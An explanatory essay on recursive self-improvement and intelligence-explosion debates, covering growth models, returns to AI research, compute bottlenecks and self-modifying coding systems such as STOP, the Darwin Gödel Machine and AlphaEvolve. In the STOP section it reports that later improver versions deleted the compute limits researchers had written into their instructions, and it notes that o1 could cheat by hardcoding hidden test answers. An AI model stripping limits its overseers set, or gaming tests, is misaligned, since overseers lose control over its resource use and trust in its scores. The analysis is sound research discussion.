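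Real populations would gain less than this, because people duplicate one another's discoveries and news of them spreads poorly. Yudkowsky doubted that 100 times as many people meant 100 times as much useful thought, especially before writing existed. He gave more weight to what farming led to. Trade required records of debts, which led to writing, and food surpluses let some people specialise. But writing and specialisation also changed how a population makes and keeps discoveries.

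It is harder to tell how far culture changes individual brains. Children who grow up without human contact develop very poorly, but this doesn't show how much of human intelligence comes from culture. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point by comparing culture to light. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop well without light either, but light doesn't contain the program for vision. If something is always present in the environment, a species can evolve to rely on it.

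Reading is a better test, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors couldn't read until recently. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults to measure their responses to speech, writing, faces and other pictures. Ten of the adults couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 as children.

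In people who read better, a region on the underside of the brain's left half responded more strongly to writing and slightly less to faces. Some areas that process vision and the sounds of speech also responded more strongly. Most of these differences appeared even in people who had learned to read as adults. The study compared different people, so other differences between them, such as schooling, may have contributed. Still, it is good evidence that a recent invention can change what parts of the brain do.

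The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks much of the human mind is like this. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children learn imitation, language and the ability to think about other people's thoughts largely from the people around them, much as they learn to read. If she is right, culture supplies some of the mechanisms of thought as well as its content. Henrich gives genes a larger role because he thinks natural selection adapted human minds to learn from others.

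Henrich argues that culture has also changed human genes. Cooking altered the selection pressures on digestion, which led to smaller teeth and stomachs, weaker jaws and shorter colons. He argues that the brain grew rapidly over the past two million years because, as know-how accumulated, selection favoured brains that could acquire and store more of it.

If Henrich is right, Yudkowsky's chain of causes was a loop for most of that time, since culture favoured better brains, which produced more culture. But the evidence about brain growth is indirect. Henrich cites studies in which children used their understanding of other minds to learn from people rather than manipulate them. These findings fit his account but don't rule out that competition between people also favoured larger brains.

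The genetic loop is far too slow to explain modern science. In humans, a gene with a 1% advantage takes many thousands of years to become common, and modern science is only about 400 years old.

| What culture changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Adding wood ash to maize | How people make discoveries |
| How a population makes discoveries | Writing and specialisation | The basic design of the brain |
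| What parts of a brain do | Learning to read | The way brain cells learn |
| Genes | Cooking and, if Henrich is right, brain growth | The change still depends on natural selection |

Learning to read changes the brain more than learning a new recipe does, but it probably belongs in the lowest of Goertzel's three grades of self-modification, because the brain reorganises itself using learning mechanisms it already has. Genetic change can alter those mechanisms, but nobody planned the genetic changes that Henrich describes.

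### Is the intelligence explosion already under way?

In 2006 the researcher Eric Baum argued to Yudkowsky that humans had surpassed apes because language let them pass on "thought-programs" and improve them together. His examples included proving theorems from axioms and the more sophisticated parts of understanding other minds. Because these programs change how people think, he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement.

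Yudkowsky accepted that much of human mental software might be cultural, but he compared cultural instructions to a sequence for pulling levers on a machine that nobody built. Telling a person to try to disprove their theories may teach them something important about how to think, but carving the same words on a rock does nothing. He also pointed out that nobody can think their neurons into running a million times faster, or move their mind onto a brain 100 times as large.

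Baum also argued that the top level of a mind might be very simple, like an auctioneer who only has to pick the highest bid. Improving the bidders alone could then work just as well as improving the auctioneer too. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a fixed top level could still improve itself. That seems right, but it weakens the case against counting culture as recursive self-improvement. If one fixed part doesn't disqualify an AI, an unchanging brain doesn't automatically disqualify a civilisation. It depends on how much of the work the fixed part does, and a brain does far more than an auctioneer.

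In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler thinks an intelligence explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, whereas Good's began with an ultraintelligent machine. Tyler argues that people and their machines together already form such a system, because nobody could design a modern processor without computers. *When Machines Improve Machines* cites a similar example from the writer Ramez Naam, who describes the chip maker Intel as a self-improving "superintelligence".

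Tyler expects people to leave the loop gradually, as machines write more of the code and people review it less often. This is plausible, and it shows why removing people need not cause a sudden jump. But he also traces the explosion back to the first brains and says that the wider "technology explosion" is another name for evolution. That makes the term too broad to help us judge whether the next stage will resemble the last.

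Yudkowsky answered people who said that humanity was already self-improving by saying that inventing farming and rewriting your own source code are different things. He wrote that people have to accept this before they can argue about whether the two would behave alike. He is right, but the distinction doesn't show that they would behave differently.

Berglund (2020) argues in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* that humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees because culture replaced biological evolution as the main way human abilities improved. This is a reply to the common argument that, because a brain only moderately better than a chimpanzee's made such a large difference, a small gain in machine intelligence could too. In Berglund's view, AI would make a similar leap only if it also acquired a new way of improving, such as recursive self-improvement or very fast coordination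 among AI systems.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, writes that without cumulative culture, each generation of animals learns a great deal, but all of it is lost when they die. Pope doubts that AI research has a comparable waste to eliminate. He thinks that even if developers could perfectly reuse the computing that went into earlier models, progress would speed up much less than it did when humans began to accumulate culture.

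A small model shows why keeping knowledge matters so much. Suppose each generation adds one useful skill and passes on a fraction f of all its skills. As in the domino model, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − f), which is 2 skills if people pass on half of what they have and 100 if they pass on 99%.

In this model, brains that are about twice as good at passing on skills can support 50 times as much culture. So Berglund may draw too sharp a contrast between a new mechanism and better brains, because a modest improvement in brains could have made the mechanism possible. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson takes a similar view of how culture and language began. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology or culture, so simple changes might have made them much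 better at both.

Berglund treats culture and recursive self-improvement as two new ways of improving. On this view, recursive self-improvement would be a break with the past, as culture was, rather than an ordinary continuation of culture.

### Brain or civilisation?

In another 2008 comment, Hanson wrote that you can describe a new thing as completely new or as another example of something familiar, depending on which features you emphasise. In this case, the description depends on what you count as the improver.

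If the improver is a human brain, culture is mostly weak self-improvement. Knowledge has grown enormously, and reading changes what some parts of the brain do, but the way brain cells learn has stayed much the same. If the improver is a civilisation, with its people, books, instruments and institutions, culture is already strong self-improvement, because writing and science made civilisations better at discovery. The AI researcher François Chollet takes the second view. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes him describing brains as modules in a much larger system that has been improving itself for a long time.

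Whether culture and science have improved the improver depends on whether the improver is a brain or a civilisation, and facts alone can't settle that. Brain scans and history can show only what culture changed. Similarly, a cyclist who buys a better bicycle may finish the same course five minutes sooner without becoming fitter. The cyclist and bicycle together are faster, but timing the ride can't show whether to count the bicycle as part of the cyclist.

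We should use the same unit of comparison for humans and AI. Self-improving AI looks new if we compare an AI program with a brain, since no person has redesigned their own brain, but it looks more like a continuation if we compare civilisations before and after AI, since both use their tools to make better tools. Comparing a single brain with an AI laboratory and its chip suppliers would be misleading, because the laboratory would look new even if its AI never changed itself.

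Either the individual mind or civilisation may still be the more useful unit for predicting what AI will do. Yudkowsky argued, in discussing Engelbart, that the brain's hidden work is what limits progress. If so, the individual mind is the better unit, because an AI that improved its own thinking could remove that limit. Hanson argued that progress depends on thousands of small insights from many people. One improved mind would still lack most of those insights, so civilisation would be the better unit if he is right.

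MIRI gives an example that supports Yudkowsky's view. Human players built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, but the program AlphaGo Zero far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate exactly, and a program can't find out whether a new drug works by playing against itself.

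## Would a self-improving process speed up differently from the processes before it?

A small model with invented numbers can show how growth changes when a process starts to improve its own improver. Let K stand for the content base, such as a stock of knowledge, and P for the strength of the improver. In weak self-improvement, P stays constant and K grows at the rate

dK/dt = P·K^φ.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If φ is positive, each discovery makes later ones easier, as calculus did in physics. If φ is negative, discoveries get harder because people have already made the easy ones.

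In strong self-improvement, a larger K also strengthens the improver. Suppose that P grows in proportion to K^ψ (psi), starting from P₀ when K is 1. The rate is then

dK/dt = P₀·K^(φ+ψ).

The table shows what happens if K starts at 1, P₀ is 0.1 a year and φ is 0.5. The improver never changes in the top row, but improves as K grows in the other two.

| ψ | First doubling of K | Second doubling | Third doubling | K after 10 years | K after 19 years |
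|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 4 | 400 |

After 10 years, the fastest process is less than twice as far along as the slowest, but after 19 years it is more than 100 times as far along. When φ + ψ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the bottom row infinitely many doublings fit into the first 20 years. Nothing real can become infinite, so something the equation leaves out must slow such a process before then.

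The human population has already grown faster than exponentially. Larger populations made more inventions, which fed still larger populations. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity in November 2026. The growth rate peaked within about ten years and then fell, as people had smaller families. Invention had sped up mainly because there were more people, so faster-than-exponential growth doesn't require AI or even better brains.

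A growth curve also shows only the sum φ + ψ. A process with φ = 1.5 and an improver that never changes would follow the same curve as the bottom row of the table, so acceleration alone can't prove that strong self-improvement is happening. Strong self-improvement can also occur during steady progress. If φ is −0.5 and ψ is 0.5, the sum is 0 and K grows by the same amount every year, because the improver gets better just fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty.

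Separating the two exponents would require holding the improver fixed and seeing whether progress slows. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine tested this on a small scale, and gains tapered off when one fixed agent made all the modifications.

### How many improvements does each improvement trigger?

Yudkowsky's domino model counts improvements instead of years. The table shows how quickly a chain of improvements grows when each one triggers an average of k more of the same size.

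| k | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 51 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 1,281 | no limit |

Early in a chain, it is hard to tell 0.9 from 1.1, especially if the improvements vary in size.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a reactor. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The pile's k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

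The pile grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in either case, so the whole difference comes from the length of a round.

Yudkowsky says he does not mean the pile as an argument by analogy, but the distinction also applies to AI. An AI can rewrite software or move to more servers fairly quickly, while a new chip factory takes years to build. If k is above 1 only when chips from new factories are included, an AI's growth could be self-sustaining but slow. If software changes alone push k above 1, growth could be very fast.

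Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, because exponentially more work brings only a steady gain. For example, if the gain is the natural logarithm of the work, a million units of work bring a gain of 13.8. Adding those 13.8 units to the next round's work raises the next gain by only about 0.00001.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
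- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, so the first AI that can keep improving itself soon pulls far ahead.

The arithmetic can't show which of these to expect. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether history can.

### Growth modes

In a paper from 2000, Hanson described the human past as a series of growth modes, each with its own fairly steady exponential rate. In round numbers, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years after they began farming, and every 15 years after industry spread. Farming made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. Another speedup in that range would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

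Hanson thus thinks a speed-up that most economists would find astonishing is possible, and his forecast doesn't depend on a machine that rewrites itself. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), he called his estimate unconditional, meaning he made it without assuming which innovation would come next. He was rather uncertain about which innovations would bring which rates. He also pointed out that his forecast and Yudkowsky's did not yet obviously conflict, because Yudkowsky predicted a much larger effect from full artificial general intelligence, which neither of them had claimed would be the next big innovation.

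The method is weak because three modes contain only two jumps, which are too few to forecast the next one reliably. The early doubling times are also rough because they rely on estimates of prehistoric populations.

Hanson used the same kind of evidence to test Yudkowsky's view that the biggest changes in history came from changes to the optimisation process itself. He listed the most dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5 billion, complex single cells at 1.8 billion, possibly sex at 1.1 billion, and animals at 0.6 billion. He counted perhaps two of the five as changes of the kind Yudkowsky meant. He added that the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have sped up growth by similar factors, whereas Yudkowsky's view implied that the arrival of humans should have had by far the largest effect. A later summary of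 Hanson's post concludes that Yudkowsky's idea is testable and that its predictions seem to be false.

That verdict is too strong. One reader objected that the list leaves out the beginning of life, which would favour Yudkowsky. Another replied that whatever came before cells left no clear fossils. Fossils record the shapes of bodies, so a change that made evolution more effective could easily go unnoticed if it didn't visibly alter bodies at the time. The comparison of humans, farming and industry is better evidence, but it also has only a few cases.

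Yudkowsky replied that several different things can make progress jump. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (November 2008) gives human evolution as an example of one of them, a cascade. His guess, which he calls unoriginal, is that an ability to model other minds, which chimpanzees share to some degree, led to better self-modelling, which supported further abilities, and so on until human brains were very different from chimpanzee brains. MinibearRex's (2012) short summary of the essay defines a cycle as a process whose completion causes it to happen more, and an insight as a piece of information that makes many other problems easier.

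Yudkowsky's next essay was about recursion. In the growth model, an insight resembles a one-time jump in K, while recursion means that ψ is above 0. He could therefore accept Hanson's data and still reject the forecast. If ψ was close to 0 for the human brain in all three modes, their growth rates contain no information about what happens when ψ rises.

This defence also rules out most of the evidence that Yudkowsky could use. When Hanson asked him in 1998 what his forecast rested on, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". No such AI existed, so he had a mechanism but no data from which to measure ψ. Hanson had a little data, but it came from processes that may be too different from a self-improving AI.

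### Must smarter designers make smarter designs?

Chalmers stated the assumption behind Good's argument more precisely. His proportionality thesis holds that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. In the domino model, this means that k is 1.

If each AI is 10% more capable than the one before, the 25th successor is nearly 11 times as capable as the original. But if the gains shrink by even a small fixed percentage each time, capability levels off. For example, if each gain is nine-tenths of the last (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), capability levels off at about 2.65 times the starting point, however many successors follow. The thesis is also about gains per generation, not per year, so progress would slow down even with equal gains if every successor took twice as long to build as the last.

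In 2010 Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important, a much larger difference than the one between their abilities. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that slightly better designers must produce only slightly better designs. But it compares two people at one moment, after other mathematicians had done much of the preparatory work, so it can't show that the designer after Turing would make an equally large advance.

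One of the philosopher David Thorstad's objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on computer chips, whose component density doubled about every two years for decades. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

These figures show diminishing returns, but they don't show that a feedback loop would die out. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is about four doublings, while chip density doubled more than 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had been able to do the research, each doubling of density could have supplied far more research effort than the next doubling needed. That didn't happen because better chips didn't replace the researchers. Chip companies also spent far more on factories, which this calculation leaves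 out.

Thorstad also argues that measures of intelligence grow much more slowly than the resources used to improve them. In chess, each doubling of computing power raises ratings by roughly the same amount, which is the pattern of diminishing returns behind Yudkowsky's "fizzle".

This objection is weakened by the fact that the size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player who gains 400 rating points goes from scoring 50% against some opponent to scoring 91%, but the next 400 points raise the score only to 99%. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much research an AI can do, and equal gains on a test might correspond to anything from a doubling of research output to no change. Thorstad's evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the thesis holds, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it does.

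He also argues that growth must eventually run into limits on energy and materials. This is certainly true, and the infinite values in the growth equations should not be taken literally. But if the limit is far above human ability, growth could accelerate for a long time before reaching it. His point that a single slow component can hold back a whole process is harder to answer.

### The returns to research

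In 2010 Anders Sandberg reviewed models of technological speed-up and noted that few dealt with an intelligence explosion. Since then, economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate the returns to research. The key quantity in many of their models is r, the number of times software capability doubles when total research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research ever done makes the software four times as capable.

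Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as capable does twice as much research per month. If r is 1, each doubling of capability requires twice as much new research as the last, but the AI systems are also twice as productive, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the research needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the systems' productivity, so progress accelerates. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

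| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Growth is exponential |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | Progress accelerates gradually |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | Progress accelerates sharply |

In the growth model at the start of the section, r equals 1/(1 − φ) when φ is below 1. The three processes compared there all had an r of 2 and differed only in ψ. So a high r doesn't cause acceleration while people do the research, because people don't become twice as productive each time software does. It indicates what would happen if AI took over the research. With full automation, ψ is 1 and r must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. If doubling capability raised research output by only about 41%, ψ would be 0.5 and r would have to exceed 2.

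Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems can do all of this research. One of the best measurements comes from image recognition, where researchers at Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of research input produced roughly 1.4 doublings in training efficiency.

Estimating r for AI research as a whole from the image-recognition figure takes a good deal of guesswork. The figure leaves out improvements such as better scaffolds, and including them would raise r. It also comes from a period when researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments, which may have made their own work look more productive than it was. And r could fall as the software approaches its limits.

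Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Progress would slow rapidly at the bottom of that range and explode at the top. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

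Their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same set of estimates, which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the two papers are not independent. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader complained that 40 pages of economic modelling and simulation make crude guesses look more solid than they are. The complaint is partly fair, because a simulation can't make its inputs more certain. But the calculation is still useful because it shows how much depends on r.

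*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence and says that existing work relies on flawed data and models. If the number of researchers and computing power rose together, it is hard to tell from historical data which caused the progress. A laboratory could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their results.

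The choice of growth theory adds to the uncertainty. Most forecasts of this kind use semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more researchers. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that a rival family of models has comparable standing among growth economists. In those models, extra researchers don't speed up growth because they spread out over a growing number of products. Both theories can explain why growth hasn't sped up even though the number of researchers has risen so much, but they could give different forecasts for many AI researchers all working on one product.

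### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and this need is a concrete example of Thorstad's bottleneck. If thinking and coding take 40% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 60%, the project would finish only 1.67 times as quickly even if the thinking and coding took no time at all.

Those who doubt that the bottleneck is severe reply that better researchers could choose more promising experiments, test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early and find bugs before a run begins. More efficient software would also let them repeat an old experiment with fewer chips. Those who think it is severe answer that some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so researchers have to test them near the full size of the newest systems, which keeps growing.

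In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important in a standard model. With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double the speed of progress on a fixed stock of chips. With an elasticity of 0.8, they could make it up to 16 times as fast. At 1 or above, the speedup has no limit. Fairly small errors in estimating the elasticity lead to very different forecasts.

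In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity with data on staff and computing power at four leading AI developers. Their estimate was 2.58 when they considered computing power alone, which would mean that extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. It fell to about zero, which would mean they can't, when they allowed for the growing size of the newest models. Both versions are reasonable and four companies provide very little data, so nobody yet knows whether a shortage of computing power would stop a loop that relied on software alone.

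The stock of chips need not stay fixed for long, though. The research organisation Forethought separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design or helps to produce more chips. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are subjective judgements. The two loops with the higher estimates are also likely to be the slowest, because they involve laboratories, machines and factories. Their slowness makes them similar to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile.

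The loops can also reinforce each other. Suppose that each improvement in software or chips triggers an average of 0.7 more in its own field and 0.4 in the other. Progress in either field alone would die out, but progress in the two together would accelerate because each improvement would trigger 1.1 others.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for faster-than-exponential growth in a network of research fields like this. Its model adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. The condition is met if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields led to a "singularity" within six years,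 in the mathematical sense of a value becoming infinite, as at year 20 in the first model.

Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That is a demanding condition, because a few tasks that resisted automation for decades could hold back everything else. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics, are more cautious about the effect of automating research. They find that growth would rise dramatically even without automated research if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

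Factories that copy themselves without improving could also produce a dramatic speed-up, so explosive growth alone would not show that recursive self-improvement was happening. A slow start would not rule it out either, because a self-improving loop might have to wait for chips. Any test would have to measure how strongly each loop feeds back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback, as future work.

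## Do AI programs that rewrite AI programs work by design or by selection?

These programs combine design and selection. A language model reads some code and proposes a change that should help, as a designer would. The system then tests the new version, and the score affects whether later versions build on it, as in selection. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to gain most from foresight, so it matters how much of the progress in these systems comes from the proposals and how much from the tests. Several research teams have tried to measure this by removing one part at a time.

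### An improver that edits itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023 is an early example. It starts with an improver, a short program that prompts a language model for better code, and runs the improver on its own code. It scores each new version by how well it improves other programs and uses the highest-scoring one for the next round.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) tested self-improvement on a puzzle in which a program must label new strings of ten bits after seeing labeled examples. The correct label depends on an unknown subset of the bits, and some of the examples are labeled wrongly. Average scores rose over the rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

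With different weights, the system got worse instead of better. Much of the optimisation therefore came from the weights, which the system could not change. This makes them a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense. Zelikman and colleagues say the system falls short of full recursive self-improvement because the language model stays the same.

They also gave five unfamiliar tasks to an improver that had developed on the puzzle. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

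Researchers asked GPT-4 to design better improvers, and some of the ones it wrote work by selection. They use genetic algorithms, a standard search method that imitates natural selection.

The researchers first wrote the limits on computing into the improver's own instructions, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could read but was not rewriting.

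### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine needed a proof before each rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a simple scaffold around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then builds up an archive of agents by repeating this cycle:

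1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one. (Selection, with some luck.)
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement. (Reasoning.)
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. (Variation, directed by the reasoning in step 2.)
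4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code. (Selection.)
5. Surviving agents attempt 50 more tasks, and the most promising attempt another 140 on the harder of two benchmarks. Each survivor joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. (Selection, because the score affects its chance of becoming a parent.)

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

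1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves 20% and has no offspring. The system therefore keeps going back to weak agents it has rarely tried.

Step 2 has no counterpart in biology. o1 sees the record of the failure and the hidden tests that the agent didn't pass, whereas a mutation in a bacterium contains no information about what killed its relatives. Seeing the tests could also let o1 cheat by suggesting that the answers be written into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

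The starting agent solved 20% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and the best agent after 80 cycles solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. People can read and understand the changes. For example, the agents gained a tool that could edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and they began to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

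Some of these improvements also helped other language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks in the scaffold that had evolved on that benchmark, compared with 19% in the original scaffold. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, raised the Polyglot scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point, perhaps because it suited the quirks of o3-mini.

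### What happens without selection, or without self-modification?

The researchers compared the full system with three altered versions. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of the exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent always edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
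| Greedy: the highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Results from two versions of the system suggest that selection mattered more than recursion. The version without an archive still had o1's advice, and its agents still rewrote themselves, but it kept every new agent that could edit code, whatever its score. It therefore had directed variation with almost no selection, and it barely improved. The version with a fixed improver had selection but no self-improvement, and it gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system.

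Recursion did seem to help, though, since the other 11 points came from letting the improver change. New agents were also less likely to be broken in the full system, where 51% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. That looks like a small gain in evolvability, because earlier changes made later variants more likely to work.

Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored lower than its parent but later led to better ones. The greedy version, which doesn't keep weaker agents, would probably have abandoned that line. Natural selection can also reach a fitter variant through a less fit one if the less fit one survives long enough, but it has no archive from which to bring back an extinct variant.

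The size of these differences is uncertain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%. But a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. Some of the full system's lead may therefore come from the extra computing.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption and found only weak support for it. They compared the scores that earlier systems used to choose parents with how well each agent's descendants did. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match.

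The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three descendants pass 20 each, for a pooled score of 90 out of 240, or 37.5%. Agent B passes 24 of 60, but its three descendants pass 33 each, for a pooled score of 123 out of 240, or 51%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to choose A if both agents had the same number of working offspring, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to choose B. The pooled measure had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

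The new system also stops testing agents that keep failing. It scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% and 50% for two earlier systems, and used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Decoder notes that the system changes the agent's architecture and control logic but not the language model.

This is selection among lineages, as in Barnett, Meister and Rainey's experiment with bacteria. In both cases, an ancestor does well because of what its descendants achieve, and nobody has to predict which ancestor that will be. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good each agent's best future descendant would be. The real system has only the record of the descendants produced so far. So one of the closest practical approaches to Schmidhuber's ideal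 designer works by borrowing more from evolution.

### How directed are the changes?

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the language models in one earlier system as "intelligent mutation operators". The phrase also suits AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. People give AlphaEvolve a working program, mark the parts it may change and write a function that scores the results. The system shows Gemini language models some earlier programs with their scores, prompts them for edits, tests the edited programs and stores the promising ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says this loop mimics natural selection, with the scoring function serving as the measure of fitness.

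But the models can generate reasons for their edits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with model output that describes an image-recognition network as rather small, then proposes a larger one and a standard technique to stop it from memorising its training examples. Human designers make paired changes like this because the first change might do harm without the second.

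AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models, gained nothing from larger ones and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve works better with more capable models and needs only thousands. This suggests that better direction can greatly reduce the number of proposals needed, although the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, since AlphaEvolve also gives its models much more information and edits much longer programs. Zelikman and colleagues saw a related effect in the Self-Taught Optimizer. When they replaced the scoring function's source code with an English description, the model produced substantial improvements less often. Its proposals therefore depended on information about the goal and were not blind.

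Directing changes toward likely improvements matters more here than in biology because each test is expensive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing a million random edits would cost $350 million, while biologists can test a million mutant bacteria in a flask for almost nothing.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, which follows from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also made a calculation used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

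AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this saving in training time feeds back into AlphaEvolve's own development, but the effect is weak. It would take 69 such savings in a row to halve the training time, and faster training doesn't by itself make a model better at finding the next saving.

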